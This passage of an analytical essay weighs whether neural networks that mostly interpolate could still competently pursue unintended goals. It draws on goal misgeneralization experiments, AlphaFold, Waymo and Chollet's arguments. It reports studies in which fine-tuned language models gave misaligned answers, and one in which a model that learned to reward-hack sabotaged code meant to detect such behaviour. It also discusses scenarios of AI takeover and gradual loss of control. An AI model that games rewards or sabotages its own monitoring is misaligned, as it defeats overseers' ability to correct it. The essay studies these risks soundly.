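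$$G(\tau)=\sum_R w(R)\,P(\tau\mid R)\qquad\text{and}\qquad D(\tau)=\sum_d w(d)\,P(\tau\mid d).$$

Goal misgeneralization occurs when the test reward is low but $G$, the figure for goal pursuit, is on average larger than $D$, the figure for a fixed rule. The researchers tested this definition on a small grid. A walker that reliably went to the goal's old location received a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that wandered at random until it hit a memorized path received 0.07. This shows that the definition can distinguish the two failures. But the researchers had scripted both walkers, and they admit that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. For CoinRun, the argument that the agent has a goal relies on observing its behavior.

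### A stricter definition

Shah and colleagues thought this definition was too broad. Under it, an agent that could no longer pursue the intended goal but was still good at something else would count as having misgeneralized its goal. They would call that a capability failure.

Their own definition adds a condition. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a small amount of extra training, would make it do the task well there. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it already does the task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization then requires that, in the test setting:

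- the model is capable of the intended goal,
- its behaviour isn't consistent with that goal, and
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

The first condition matters because the objector's natural reply to CoinRun is that the agent never learned what a coin is. If so, missing the coin is ordinary incompetence, and the case is little evidence that an agent can competently pursue the wrong goal.

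Armstrong and colleagues provide a rough test of this. Their ACE agent first trained on ordinary levels, then explored 50 levels with moved coins without any reward. It produced two hypotheses about what the reward had been for, and a person picked the right one. After another 100,000 time steps of training on that hypothesis, one two-thousandth of the original training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. It seems to have already had most of the skill it needed to go for the coin. The evidence is limited because ACE is a proprietary algorithm that its own developers tested, and the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins.

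Shah and colleagues have a clearer example in an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it could learn the order by following an expert bot. The researchers later replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, and the agent followed that bot too. It navigated the obstacles well but kept accumulating penalties, even though its inputs included past rewards. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck.

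The added condition won't satisfy every objector. Some might say that a network can't handle novelty if it needs retraining to do the right thing in a new situation. They can use "capable" that way, but then they can't infer that a network is harmless because it isn't capable, since the sphere-visiting agent did the wrong thing well without any retraining.

### Near neighbours of the training levels

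The CoinRun and sphere-visiting agents are evidence against the general version's assumption that competence and goals fail together. In the two-by-two table, the CoinRun agent belongs in the cell people worry about, where skill transfers but the goal does not.

But CoinRun is poor evidence that skills carry over to *very* new situations. Cobbe and colleagues' game is easy enough that, given enough levels and training, their algorithms learn a nearly optimal policy for all of its levels. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, but the same generator still produced the lava, monsters and platforms. An interpolationist therefore seems right to say that the test levels closely resembled the training levels and that the agent's jumping was ordinary interpolation. Moving the coin tested the agent's goal in a new way but required only familiar skills.

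What fails also depends on what the experimenters change. In slides on the same work, Langosco and colleagues describe a capability failure in CoinRun that they produced by altering the image's contrast. If they had run only that experiment, CoinRun would support the objector. The two experiments show that skills and goals can fail separately, but they don't show which usually fails first.

Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so those examples provide little evidence of how likely it is in practice. Estimating that likelihood requires varying the training and test conditions much more widely. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attempts this with over 100 training pipelines, testing each resulting agent in more than 250 out-of-distribution environments. The paper tries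 to predict what an agent will do in unseen environments from how it was trained, and notes that researchers know comparatively little about how a *sequence* of training stages affects that behavior.

A coverage objector can accept everything so far, because she already expects competence where data is dense, and the agent used its skills only in that region. But she has to give up the assumption that a system must go far from its training data before it can competently do the wrong thing.

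### Whether capabilities generalize further than goals

Some people who worry about AI risk make a much stronger claim than CoinRun supports. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that AI systems will at some point start to work well in domains far beyond their training, including ones that let them reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees don't. He called this the "sharp left turn" and predicted that the systems' alignment would not generalize along with their capabilities.

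The usual argument for the asymmetry is that the world corrects mistaken beliefs and bad plans, because they lead to failure whatever one is trying to do, but nothing similar corrects a goal. Langosco and colleagues use the standard analogy of human evolution. Natural selection favoured genetic fitness, but people care more about things like food and love than about having as many descendants as possible.

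People who raise the interpolation objection dispute only the transfer of skill, because they doubt that networks will ever act competently so far from their training data.

Other critics accept that capabilities might generalize a long way but dispute the asymmetry. Beren Millidge has argued that alignment is likely to generalize *further* than capabilities, partly because judging whether an outcome is good is usually easier than bringing it about. A model might recognize a bad result in a situation where it would not know how to act. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Steven Byrnes sets out both positions and traces some of the disagreement to how much autonomy each side has in mind, from a system that people supervise closely to one that finds things out for itself. He ends up mostly pessimistic, though he suggests some approaches that might work.

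The intended goal generalized well in the CoinRun agent trained with coins in the rightmost fifth of the level, but not in the ordinary agent. These are small examples, one for each of the two possibilities, so they don't settle which is correct.

In 2023, Hadshar called the evidence for goal misgeneralization speculative. Every example she found was a demonstration, sometimes with a crude difference between training and test, and she found no real-world harm. She also noted that researchers could only observe behaviour, so they couldn't know what goal, if any, a system had learned. She thought that in real settings a wrong goal often brings a failure of capability, as in her example of the skin-lesion classifier that relied on rulers.

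Shah and colleagues list the same classifier as a possible case of goal misgeneralization, in which the goal is to detect rulers and the capability is to detect features of images. Under the stricter definition, one could test this by removing the rulers, tuning the classifier briefly, and seeing whether it can then find tumours. If it can't, Hadshar's description is the better one. Even if it can, her practical point stands, because a hospital that tests the classifier on varied photographs will see bad diagnoses and probably won't use it. That protection depends on the hospital thinking to run the test, and Shah and colleagues consider it a core difficulty to anticipate all the relevant kinds of variety before deployment.

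### Language models and emergent misalignment

These game-playing agents are small and old by current standards, but Shah and colleagues also studied large language models, including the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. They prompted Gopher with ten example arithmetic problems, each with two unknown variables whose values it had to ask for. Gopher correctly handled new problems with one or three unknowns. But when a problem had none, such as 6 + 2, it would ask "What's 6?" and then give the right answer. Its arithmetic skill had carried over to the new problems, along with an unwanted rule to ask at least one question.

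Researchers have since found that narrow training can produce much broader dispositions. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On eight selected open-ended questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The researchers filtered out incoherent answers, so these weren't just nonsense from a damaged model.

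The content of the code wasn't enough to produce the effect. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the fine-tuned model did not become broadly misaligned. The misaligned model seems to have generalized something like malice towards the user, which is far from the coding task on any ordinary measure of similarity.

The interpolationist has a decent reply to this as well. Language models learn from text that includes plenty of villains, so fine-tuning might only have made a familiar kind of character more likely to appear in answer to familiar kinds of questions. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) support this reading in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They found internal features corresponding to misaligned personas, and a few hundred benign examples were enough to restore good behaviour. But even if familiar villains explain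 why the disposition spread, it still spread, and the explanation suggests that a system's goals may depend on associations its developers never thought about.

It is less clear how coherent the disposition is. A model that gives a malicious answer one time in five is not behaving very consistently. Later experiments produced stronger effects. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on harmful advice, such as bad medical advice, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, with 99% of answers coherent. Betley and colleagues reported misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases when they published their work in *Nature* in January 2026. But "coherent" in these studies means that an individual answer makes sense, so a model can score 99% without pursuing the same outcome from one conversation to the next.

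MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) came closer to testing action in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real coding environments where it could cheat. It learned to cheat and also showed misalignment on tests unrelated to cheating. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this sort of behaviour, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat, but some of the misalignment persisted when it acted as an agent.

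Sabotaging a detector is harder for the split objector to dismiss than an unpleasant answer to a question, because it takes several competent steps towards an outcome nobody asked for. She can still point out that each attempt took place within a single assignment, while her claim is about months of decisions in changing circumstances. We can't infer from a 12% rate of sabotage on one task whether a model would keep to the same purpose for that long.

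## AlphaFold and driverless cars: large effects with limited handling of novelty

A system that works well only near its training data can still be very useful. How useful it can get bears directly on the bridge premise, that transforming the world takes coherent action in novel situations. Two examples already in wide use are AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in several American cities. Both depend heavily on familiar conditions, and both do work that people used to find slow, expensive or dangerous.

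### Protein shapes

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* gives the example of myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. A pocket in myoglobin holds an iron-containing molecule, and the pocket's shape lets the iron take up and release oxygen. Finding a protein's shape by experiment is expensive and usually means crystallizing the protein and analysing how X-rays scatter off the crystal. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind announced in 2020, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence.

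AlphaFold 2 lines up similar protein sequences from different organisms and compares them, as The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* explains. This helps because when two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one is often accompanied by a compensating mutation in the other. AlphaFold 2 can therefore infer something about a protein's shape from the sequences of its relatives, even if nobody has determined the shape of any of them.

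*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) credits AlphaFold 2 with real generalization to difficult proteins that have no relatives in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures. The paper attributes this to patterns in billions of known sequences, and notes that AlphaFold 2 does worse on "orphan" proteins that lack such sequences. A protein can therefore be far from every known structure and still be well covered by other data, which makes it harder to say what counts as novel.

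Within those limits, the predictions are remarkably accurate. Every two years, researchers test prediction methods in a contest called CASP. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, which covers the 2024 round, found no incorrectly predicted folds among single protein domains, the parts of a protein that fold as a unit. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* adds that this success applies mainly to proteins at least distantly related to known structures, and advises caution with the rest.

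### How accuracy falls with distance from the training data

Drug developers also need to know how a protein binds a ligand, here a small molecule such as a drug. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts the structure of the protein and ligand together. In a study first published in 2025, Škrinjar and colleagues tested whether such methods had moved beyond memorization. They collected 2,600 protein–ligand structures released after the September 2021 training cutoff of AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs. For each structure, they looked for the most similar training example, measuring similarity as the overlap between the two ligands' shapes and chemical features multiplied by the share of the binding pocket that the two proteins have in common. They counted a prediction as successful if the ligand was within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of its true position and its contacts with the protein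 were accurate.

All four programs succeeded less often as similarity fell. Walters, in *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*, describes the decline as almost linear. *Pearl* (2025), which presents a rival program, gives AlphaFold 3 a success rate of 74.4% on the whole benchmark, using a somewhat looser test. In the least familiar group, with similarity scores of 0 to 20 out of 100, AlphaFold 3 succeeded 23.3% of the time, according to figures from its developers' sister company published in Clinical Laboratory International's *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*.

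To test whether the unfamiliar cases were simply harder, Škrinjar and colleagues ran conventional physics-based docking software, giving it the protein's true shape and the pocket's location. The software did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar cases. They also wrote a simple program that copied the ligand's position from the closest training example, and on the most familiar targets it did nearly as well as AlphaFold 3. AlphaFold 3 usually found the right pocket, so the main difficulty seems to be an unfamiliar ligand position in an otherwise familiar place.

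Walters describes a stranger result from Masters and colleagues, who took three proteins and replaced every amino acid within 3.5 ångströms of the ligand with glycine, the smallest amino acid. This removed most of what had held the ligand in place, but AlphaFold 3 still put it within about 2 ångströms of its old position. Three proteins are a small sample, but this looks a lot like recalling an answer. Walters also discusses an experiment that suggests data coverage doesn't guarantee competence. Several programs often put a ligand in a protein's main binding site when it belonged in a secondary one, even though their training data probably included the correct structures. Most training structures for those proteins showed ligands in the main site, and the programs seem to have followed that pattern.

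The related sequences that helped AlphaFold 2 also help here. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested the open-source program Boltz-2 on 50 targets from novel protein families and 50 from familiar ones. Boltz-2 succeeded on 66% of the familiar targets with or without related sequences, but on the novel targets its success rate was 46% with them and 2% without them. A system can therefore appear to cope with novelty because someone has supplied relevant data when using it.

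Boltz-2 trained on over 25,000 more archive entries than its predecessor, but Škrinjar and colleagues found no clear improvement on targets that were equally unfamiliar to each model. The extra data did mean that more of the test targets counted as familiar. A coverage objector would expect this, since she thinks training extends the region where a network is competent without making it any better outside that region.

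A newer system complicates her view. Isomorphic Labs (2026), DeepMind's drug-discovery spin-off, announced IsoDDE in February and claimed it was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the least familiar targets. Clinical Laboratory International gives the figure as 50%. The company hasn't released the system or explained how it works. Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* quotes Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, who thinks the result suggests "something pretty novel". A scientist at the drug company Takeda pointed out that Isomorphic had sought access to drug companies' private structures and that outsiders couldn't tell how much these had contributed. One of Boltz-2's developers doubted that private data was essential.

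If it was, targets that look unfamiliar compared with the public archive may have been familiar to IsoDDE. Private data can improve predictions. Inc. Russia reported in September 2026 that researchers had further trained OpenFold3, an open counterpart of AlphaFold 3, on 20,167 structures from five drug companies. The share of its predictions that were highly accurate rose from about a third to over half on 1,056 test structures, though the work had not yet been peer reviewed.

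Users could tolerate many failures if they could tell which predictions to distrust. Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, tested this on seven programs, each of which made 25 predictions per target. Where some of the 25 were right and some wrong, picking the one with the highest confidence score succeeded 60.4% of the time, against 58.6% for picking at random. The score was more useful for comparing targets. Given one target the program had got right and one it had got wrong, the score was higher for the right one about 76% of the time. A measure of how closely the 25 predictions agreed raised this to about 87%. So there are usable signs that a program is likely to get a target wrong, and agreement among its predictions is a better sign than its confidence score.

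### What AlphaFold changed

AlphaFold's public database contains over 200 million predicted structures, and according to FEBS Network's *AlphaFold five years on*, more than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries have used it. AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Its predictions can be useful even when they are imperfect. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* cites earlier searches in which AlphaFold 2's models led to about as many new ligands as experimental structures did, and of similar quality.

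AlphaFold 2's effect on the pace of research is less clear. Google DeepMind (2025) cites an independent analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, in which researchers who used it submitted over 40% more novel experimental structures. Yet *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, an economic study of AlphaFold 2's release, found that the rate of experimental structure determination remained almost unchanged. These findings could both be true if the users were unusually productive researchers anyway, or if their gains were too small a part of the field to show up in the total.

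AlphaFold removed a bottleneck in one science, which is a large effect but not a transformative one by Karnofsky's definition. It would be transformative only if it led to a change comparable to the industrial revolution, and Isomorphic's own drugs had not reached clinical trials as of February 2026. But AlphaFold's developers received a Nobel Prize for it despite its marked weaknesses on unfamiliar inputs, so "it only interpolates" is a poor reason to expect small effects.

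### The long tail of driving

Most driving is routine, but it is hard to automate because of the long tail. Engineers use this term for the many situations that are each rare but together fairly common, such as a mattress in the fast lane or a police officer waving cars through a red light.

Some invented numbers show why collecting data doesn't quickly get rid of it. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation, and each comes up on average once in 100 million miles. A car then meets some odd situation every 10,000 miles. After a fleet has driven 220 million miles, the chance that it has never met a particular kind is

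$$e^{-220/100}\approx0.11.$$

About 1,100 kinds of situation would still be new to the fleet. In a week of 4 million miles, it would encounter around 44 situations of these kinds. Real roads are probably worse, because rare situations don't come in a fixed number of kinds, and some kinds are much rarer than others.

Waymo's fleet has driven about that far. It copes partly by limiting the unfamiliar situations its cars must handle alone. The cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) notes, and remote staff can help a car that doesn't know what to do. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on autonomous driving from 2017 to 2022, said on a podcast in 2025 that humans were more involved than people might expect, though he didn't know the full extent, and that in a sense the person had only moved out of sight. Waymo also adds data on dangerous situations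 without waiting for them to happen, for example by reconstructing fatal crashes and testing how its system would avoid a collision.

A driverless car also has the advantage that it can usually slow down or stop when it meets something it can't interpret. This sometimes annoys other drivers and is occasionally dangerous, but it means that the car often needs only to recognize that a situation is strange, and can leave the solution to somebody else.

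Waymo (2026) analyzed more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026 and reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury. Waymo's public dashboard puts the difference at 47 serious crashes, which implies that its cars had about 3 where average drivers would have had about 50.

Critics object that Waymo would look safer than it was if it drove only on safe streets and compared itself with people who drive everywhere. Waymo (2023) said that fair comparisons have to account for road types, traffic, weather and hours of operation. Its current benchmark uses human crashes in its own service areas, which answers much of the objection, but roads and trips vary within those areas. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates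 still consider the data incomplete. The rarest disasters are also hard to rule out. By the same arithmetic as before, a type of catastrophe that happens once in 100 million miles would have about an 11% chance of not having happened yet.

Even a fair comparison of safety records would leave out what matters most for the bridge premise, which is how much human driving the system can take over. So far that is very little. When Waymo's total stood at about 170 million miles, it reported driving over 4 million miles a week, or roughly 200 million a year. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so this is less than one mile in ten thousand. About 90% of the miles on Waymo's dashboard come from Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo has grown quickly, having announced its first million driverless miles only in February 2023. But even if driverless cars took over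 every road, that would automate one kind of work, well short of Karnofsky's threshold of most jobs or more than half of wages.

### Whether covered tasks could add up

So neither system is transformative. A coverage objector could still say that a thousand such systems might transform the world, and that she never expected one to do so alone.

Suppose machines make the covered tasks practically free, and people carry on with the rest at the same pace. If those tasks took up a share $s$ of working time, and the economy needs both kinds of task in fixed proportions, output per worker can rise by a factor of at most

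$$\frac{1}{1-s}.$$

If driving takes up 3% of working time, automating all of it raises output by about 3%. If the automated tasks take up 80% of working time, output could rise fivefold, and machines would be doing work that had earned well over half of wages. That would be transformative by Karnofsky's definition, even though people would still handle everything novel.

People can also arrange things so that fewer situations are new to the network. Waymo maps a city before it opens there, and drug companies can pool their protein structures. Every strange case that a person resolves can become training data. A network might therefore take over more and more work without getting better at handling novelty.

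The factor of five is an upper limit, though, and hard to approach. If a job has 20 tasks, each with an independent 95% chance of being covered, the chance that all of them are covered is only about 36% ($0.95^{20}$). Somebody has to stay to notice when the remaining tasks come up and do them. Broster and colleagues' results suggest that noticing them is a separate problem.

Some kinds of work are also valuable mainly for what is new in them. Walters reports a disagreement about how far this is true of drug discovery. People who develop the prediction programs tend to say that most projects involve targets similar to known ones, where the programs do well, while many drug researchers say that most effort goes into new targets. He suspects the truth is in between. Because a discovery only needs to be made once, research fields also tend to move away from what they have already covered.

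Strategy and conflict are harder still, because an opponent reacts. Suppose a system handles 99.9% of situations well. On a road, where nobody chooses situations to defeat it, it fails about once in a thousand. An opponent who can look for the remaining 0.1% might make it fail nearly every time. More data helps less than it would on a road, because the opponent can look for other situations the system still handles badly.

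I find the case for accumulation plausible for much of the economy and weak for original research and conflict.

### Large effects that arrive slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defend a related view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change nearly everything. Better AI methods have no economic effect until somebody builds useful products with them, and organizations then take even longer to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect people to remain in control of AI systems and to spend a growing share of their work supervising them.

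Their view is compatible with transformative AI, since Karnofsky defines that by comparison with the industrial revolution, which took generations. It also suggests how networks with a limited ability to handle novelty could bring about a change on that scale. If adoption takes decades, people have that long to map the roads and deal with the exceptions.

A serious reply is that software can spread faster than electric motors did. In July 2021, researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of AlphaFold's predictions virtually overnight. AI developers can also use their own systems for AI research without waiting for hospitals or courts to adopt them. If that research made the systems much better, slow adoption elsewhere would do little to delay very capable AI.

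AlphaFold only partly supports this reply, because immediate access to it seems to have left the overall rate of experimental work roughly unchanged. The fast route also depends on AI systems doing original research, where coverage is thinnest. So the bridge premise may be roughly right about a fast transformation driven by automated research but wrong about a slow one driven by automating routine work.

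### The coverage version as a claim about alignment

The short reply to the objector is therefore weaker than it looked. The reply works only if the bridge premise holds for every route to transformation, and the premise probably fails on one slow, heavily supervised route. On that route, a coverage objector can expect transformative AI and still predict that the AI won't competently pursue unintended goals in situations nobody prepared it for. That prediction is about alignment as well as capability, as in the worked example with a weakened bridge premise.

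The two cases also give her the limit she was missing, one that would let networks transform an economy but not take it over. A Waymo car is competent partly because people map its streets, answer its questions and put up with it when it stops. A system that turned against people would lose that help, face opponents looking for its gaps, and have no safe way to stop.

This limit protects against an open struggle much better than against a gradual loss of control, because people would keep cooperating throughout a gradual one. Ngo and colleagues describe such a case, in which AI assistants slowly come to run large companies. The limit also doesn't stay fixed, because whoever pays to automate hacking or military planning will also collect the data.

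## François Chollet and Raphaël Millière: limits tied to a test

François Chollet, whose textbook describes neural networks as curves fitted to data, wrote Keras, a popular deep-learning library, and co-founded ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on unfamiliar problems. He has also argued against a well-known scenario in which machines improve themselves until they leave human intelligence far behind. Most of his reasons have nothing to do with neural networks or whether they only interpolate.

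### The case against an intelligence explosion

In his 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet rejects a scenario in which a "seed AI", a machine slightly better than people at solving problems in general, designs a better AI, which designs a better one, and so on very quickly. In his summary, part of which Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet argues that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so there is no such thing as general intelligence. He also argues that our environment currently limits us more than our brains do, and that much of human intelligence sits outside the brain, in civilization.

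He supported the first ground with the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. For example, three coin flips can come out in eight ways. Any rule for predicting the third flip from the first two will be right in exactly four of them, because each pair can be followed by heads or tails.

MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) accepts the theorem but points out that the real world isn't a random draw from all possible worlds. Its example is Laplace's rule for a coin of unknown bias. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, the rule gives the next flip a chance of heads of

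$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}.$$

Someone who always guesses 0.73 will do slightly better than Laplace's rule if that is the coin's bias, and very badly if the bias is 0.07. After 7 heads in 100 flips, Laplace's rule gives 8/102, or about 0.08, so it is more general than the fixed guess. A person who can also spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails is more general still. This reply seems right to the extent that the argument is about human-level generality. A machine can be better than people at the problems the world contains without being able to solve every possible problem.

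Chollet also doubted that a newborn human brain would survive long in an octopus's body. MIRI answers that people learn to fly aeroplanes and have walked on the Moon, though their ancestors did neither.

The point about civilization is harder to dismiss. Chollet noted that children who grow up without human culture don't develop normal human abilities. MIRI's counterexample is Go. AlphaGo first learned from human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none and taught itself in three days to play far better than any person. But a program can play millions of games of Go quickly, and each game has a clear winner. People acquired much of what they know about medicine or engineering through slow, expensive trials, and a machine can't rerun those trials internally. It could read about them, though, so civilization's knowledge is less of an obstacle than Chollet's argument requires.

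He developed the argument about bottlenecks in *François Chollet*, a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Recursive self-improvement is real, he said, and science is our best example of it, since it produces computers and instruments that speed up further research. Yet science has made roughly linear progress while consuming exponentially growing resources, he argued, citing Michael Nielsen's work on the significance of discoveries over time. The first people in a field make the easy discoveries, which leaves those who come later with more to learn, more colleagues to keep up with and more expensive experiments to run.

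That pattern doesn't quite rule out an explosion, as a toy model shows. Suppose research effort grows at a steady rate $g$, and each further step of progress requires the same proportional increase in all the effort spent so far. If total effort rises from $C_0$ to $C$, the gain, measured in years of progress at the old pace, is

$$S=\frac{1}{g}\ln\frac{C}{C_0}.$$

If effort doubles every 15 years, $g$ is about 0.046, and all past effort comes to about 22 years' worth at the current rate. If AI then multiplies the rate of effort by 1,000 overnight, the total rises from 22 to 1,022 after a year, so $S$ is about 83 years of progress. The second year adds about 15 more, and the tenth only about 2. The same assumptions that gave linear progress now give a burst followed by a slowdown.

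Chollet answers that relieving one constraint exposes another. AI might multiply the number of researchers without multiplying laboratories or clinical trials. AlphaFold fits this argument, since it made protein structures easier to predict but seems to have left the overall pace of experimental work almost unchanged. The argument is therefore decent for sciences that depend on experiments and weaker for software and mathematics, where most of the work is thinking.

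In the same interview he compared belief in an intelligence explosion to religious stories of an apocalypse followed by paradise. The resemblance might explain why people like the idea, but it isn't evidence about machines.

### Skill, intelligence and the fitted curve

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet distinguishes levels of generalization, which he also uses in *Deep Learning with Python*. Local generalization means coping with new examples of a kind the designers prepared for, such as a photograph of an unfamiliar cat. Broad generalization means coping with situations within one domain that nobody foresaw. His examples are a car that can handle anything on the road and a robot that can walk into any kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalization means adapting to something radically new with little or no data, as people do. He places ordinary deep learning at the local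 level.

He treats intelligence as an efficiency ratio, roughly

$$\text{intelligence}\approx\frac{\text{range of new situations handled}}{\text{built-in knowledge}+\text{experience}}.$$

Chollet writes that a network learning to land a rocket on the Moon would need tens of thousands of trial launches, or even millions, while people worked out the physics and needed one or a few. If intelligence is measured by how few trials a system needs to learn, a system can be extremely skilled but hardly intelligent. With nearly unlimited data, even a program that looks up the most similar stored example could play video games at a superhuman level.

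This matters for risk because a skill can do damage even if the system acquired it inefficiently. A program that needed a billion examples to become good at breaking into computers can still break into them. Chollet's measure indicates how well the program will do when the defences change in a way its examples didn't cover.

By 2024 Chollet was mainly criticizing large language models. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that year that OpenAI had set back progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) by five to ten years, a remark Afifi-Sabet revisits in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. He objected that language models had drawn money away from other approaches, though he allowed that they could still become more powerful, more autonomous and more useful to businesses. His complaint about the delay is some evidence that his doubts about catastrophe don't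 depend on AGI being far away, since he would then have reason to welcome a delay.

Chollet's textbook explains why he expects language models to fall short. He compares a language model to a database that stores knowledge and small text-processing programs as points on a curve, so that a user can also retrieve anything in between. When asked to explain how to sort a list in Python in the voice of a pirate, the model retrieves a fact and a style and combines them. Changing "pirate" to "buccaneer" retrieves a nearby point and gives a slightly different answer. But the stored programs can fail on small variations. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT would say that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same, because it had seen the trick question with equal weights so often.

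Chollet holds that more scale won't fix this, because the problem comes from curve fitting itself. He still expects curve fitting to have large effects, and writes that automating tasks from data is "a game changer for essentially every industry". That puts him near the coverage version of the interpolation objection, and it means he couldn't consistently dismiss transformative AI just by saying that networks interpolate.

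### Which doubts would outlast the arrival of general AI

Chollet expects general AI to come from a different design. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* describes his plan, which his laboratory Ndea is pursuing. A deep network would extract reusable ideas from large amounts of data and keep them in a growing library. When a new problem arrived, the network would suggest promising pieces, and a search procedure would assemble them into a program for that problem. The suggestions are meant to keep the search small enough to finish. The system would add to its library as it solved problems, so it would improve with experience.

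Suppose this works and the system meets ARC Prize's definition of AGI, the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. That would affect some of his grounds for doubt differently from others.

| Ground for doubting an explosion | If general AI arrives by Chollet's route |
|---|---|
| The AI systems of 2017 were extremely narrow | It disappears, because the new system isn't narrow |
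| All intelligence is specialized | It loses most of its force, because a system as specialized as a human being is general enough to matter |
| Intelligence needs a body, an environment and a culture | It weakens, because the system would have tools, people to work with and the written record |
| Improving one part of a system exposes a bottleneck elsewhere | It survives, because it never depended on how the system works |
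| The explosion story resembles a myth | It survives unchanged, with as little bearing on machines as before |

The only substantial argument left is the one about bottlenecks, which concerns speed. If Chollet is right, a general AI would improve steadily and people would have longer to notice mistakes, which would be a real benefit. But a system that improves slowly can still have the wrong goals, and bottlenecks don't make the right ones more likely. Chollet's argument therefore casts doubt on Carlsmith's fifth premise, that the damage would scale until humanity had permanently lost power, but not on his third, about the difficulty of alignment.

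Two of Chollet's other claims give reason for worry. In the podcast he distinguished being intelligent from being human-like, and said that people could build intelligent agents that aren't human-like at all. If so, general AI wouldn't automatically have human concerns. His textbook also describes a "shortcut rule" that whoever optimizes a single measure of success will achieve it at the expense of everything the measure leaves out. His example is Netflix's 2009 contest for better film recommendations. The winning team had pursued accuracy alone, and its system was so complicated that Netflix never used it. The boat that drove in circles collecting points is the same kind of failure. A learner that needs less experience to find a solution would presumably also need less to find a shortcut.

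### The ARC tests and Chollet's forecasts

Chollet designed the first ARC test, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2018 and 2019 to measure adaptation rather than stored skill. Each puzzle shows three or four pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so in theory nobody can practise for them. Between 2019 and 2025, developers scaled up their basic language models about 50,000-fold, and scores rose from 0% to around 10%. Chollet writes that a reader of his book would easily score above 95%.

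The breakthrough came in December 2024 from OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It scored 75.7% within the contest's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, at a cost of over $20,000 per puzzle. OpenAI had trained it on the public practice puzzles. Chollet said o3 showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models" and that all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating (quoted in Willison 2024).

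Chollet attributes o3's result to what he calls test-time adaptation, which means that a system searches, reasons or even retrains itself while working on a problem. On his account, a plain language model retrieves a stored program, whereas o3 could in effect build one. He can fairly say that his original claim stands, because scale alone didn't produce the result, and the 10% figure supports him. But the claim now covers much less than it seemed to, because it applies only to frozen networks that answer straight away. The systems that OpenAI went on to build fall outside that limit, though they are still large neural networks.

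Chollet also became more cautious about what ARC-AGI-1 had shown. In a later comment that Willison collected, he called it the most basic test of its kind. He thought that a system that failed it had almost no ability to adapt, and that passing it showed some fluid intelligence but little about how close a system was to human level. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, o3 initially scored between 1% and 2%. By December 2025 top scores had reached 40–50%, according to a Fast Company article reproduced in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*. The article describes developers trying to anticipate every possible kind of task. Chollet expected them to do the same with the next test, though at greater cost.

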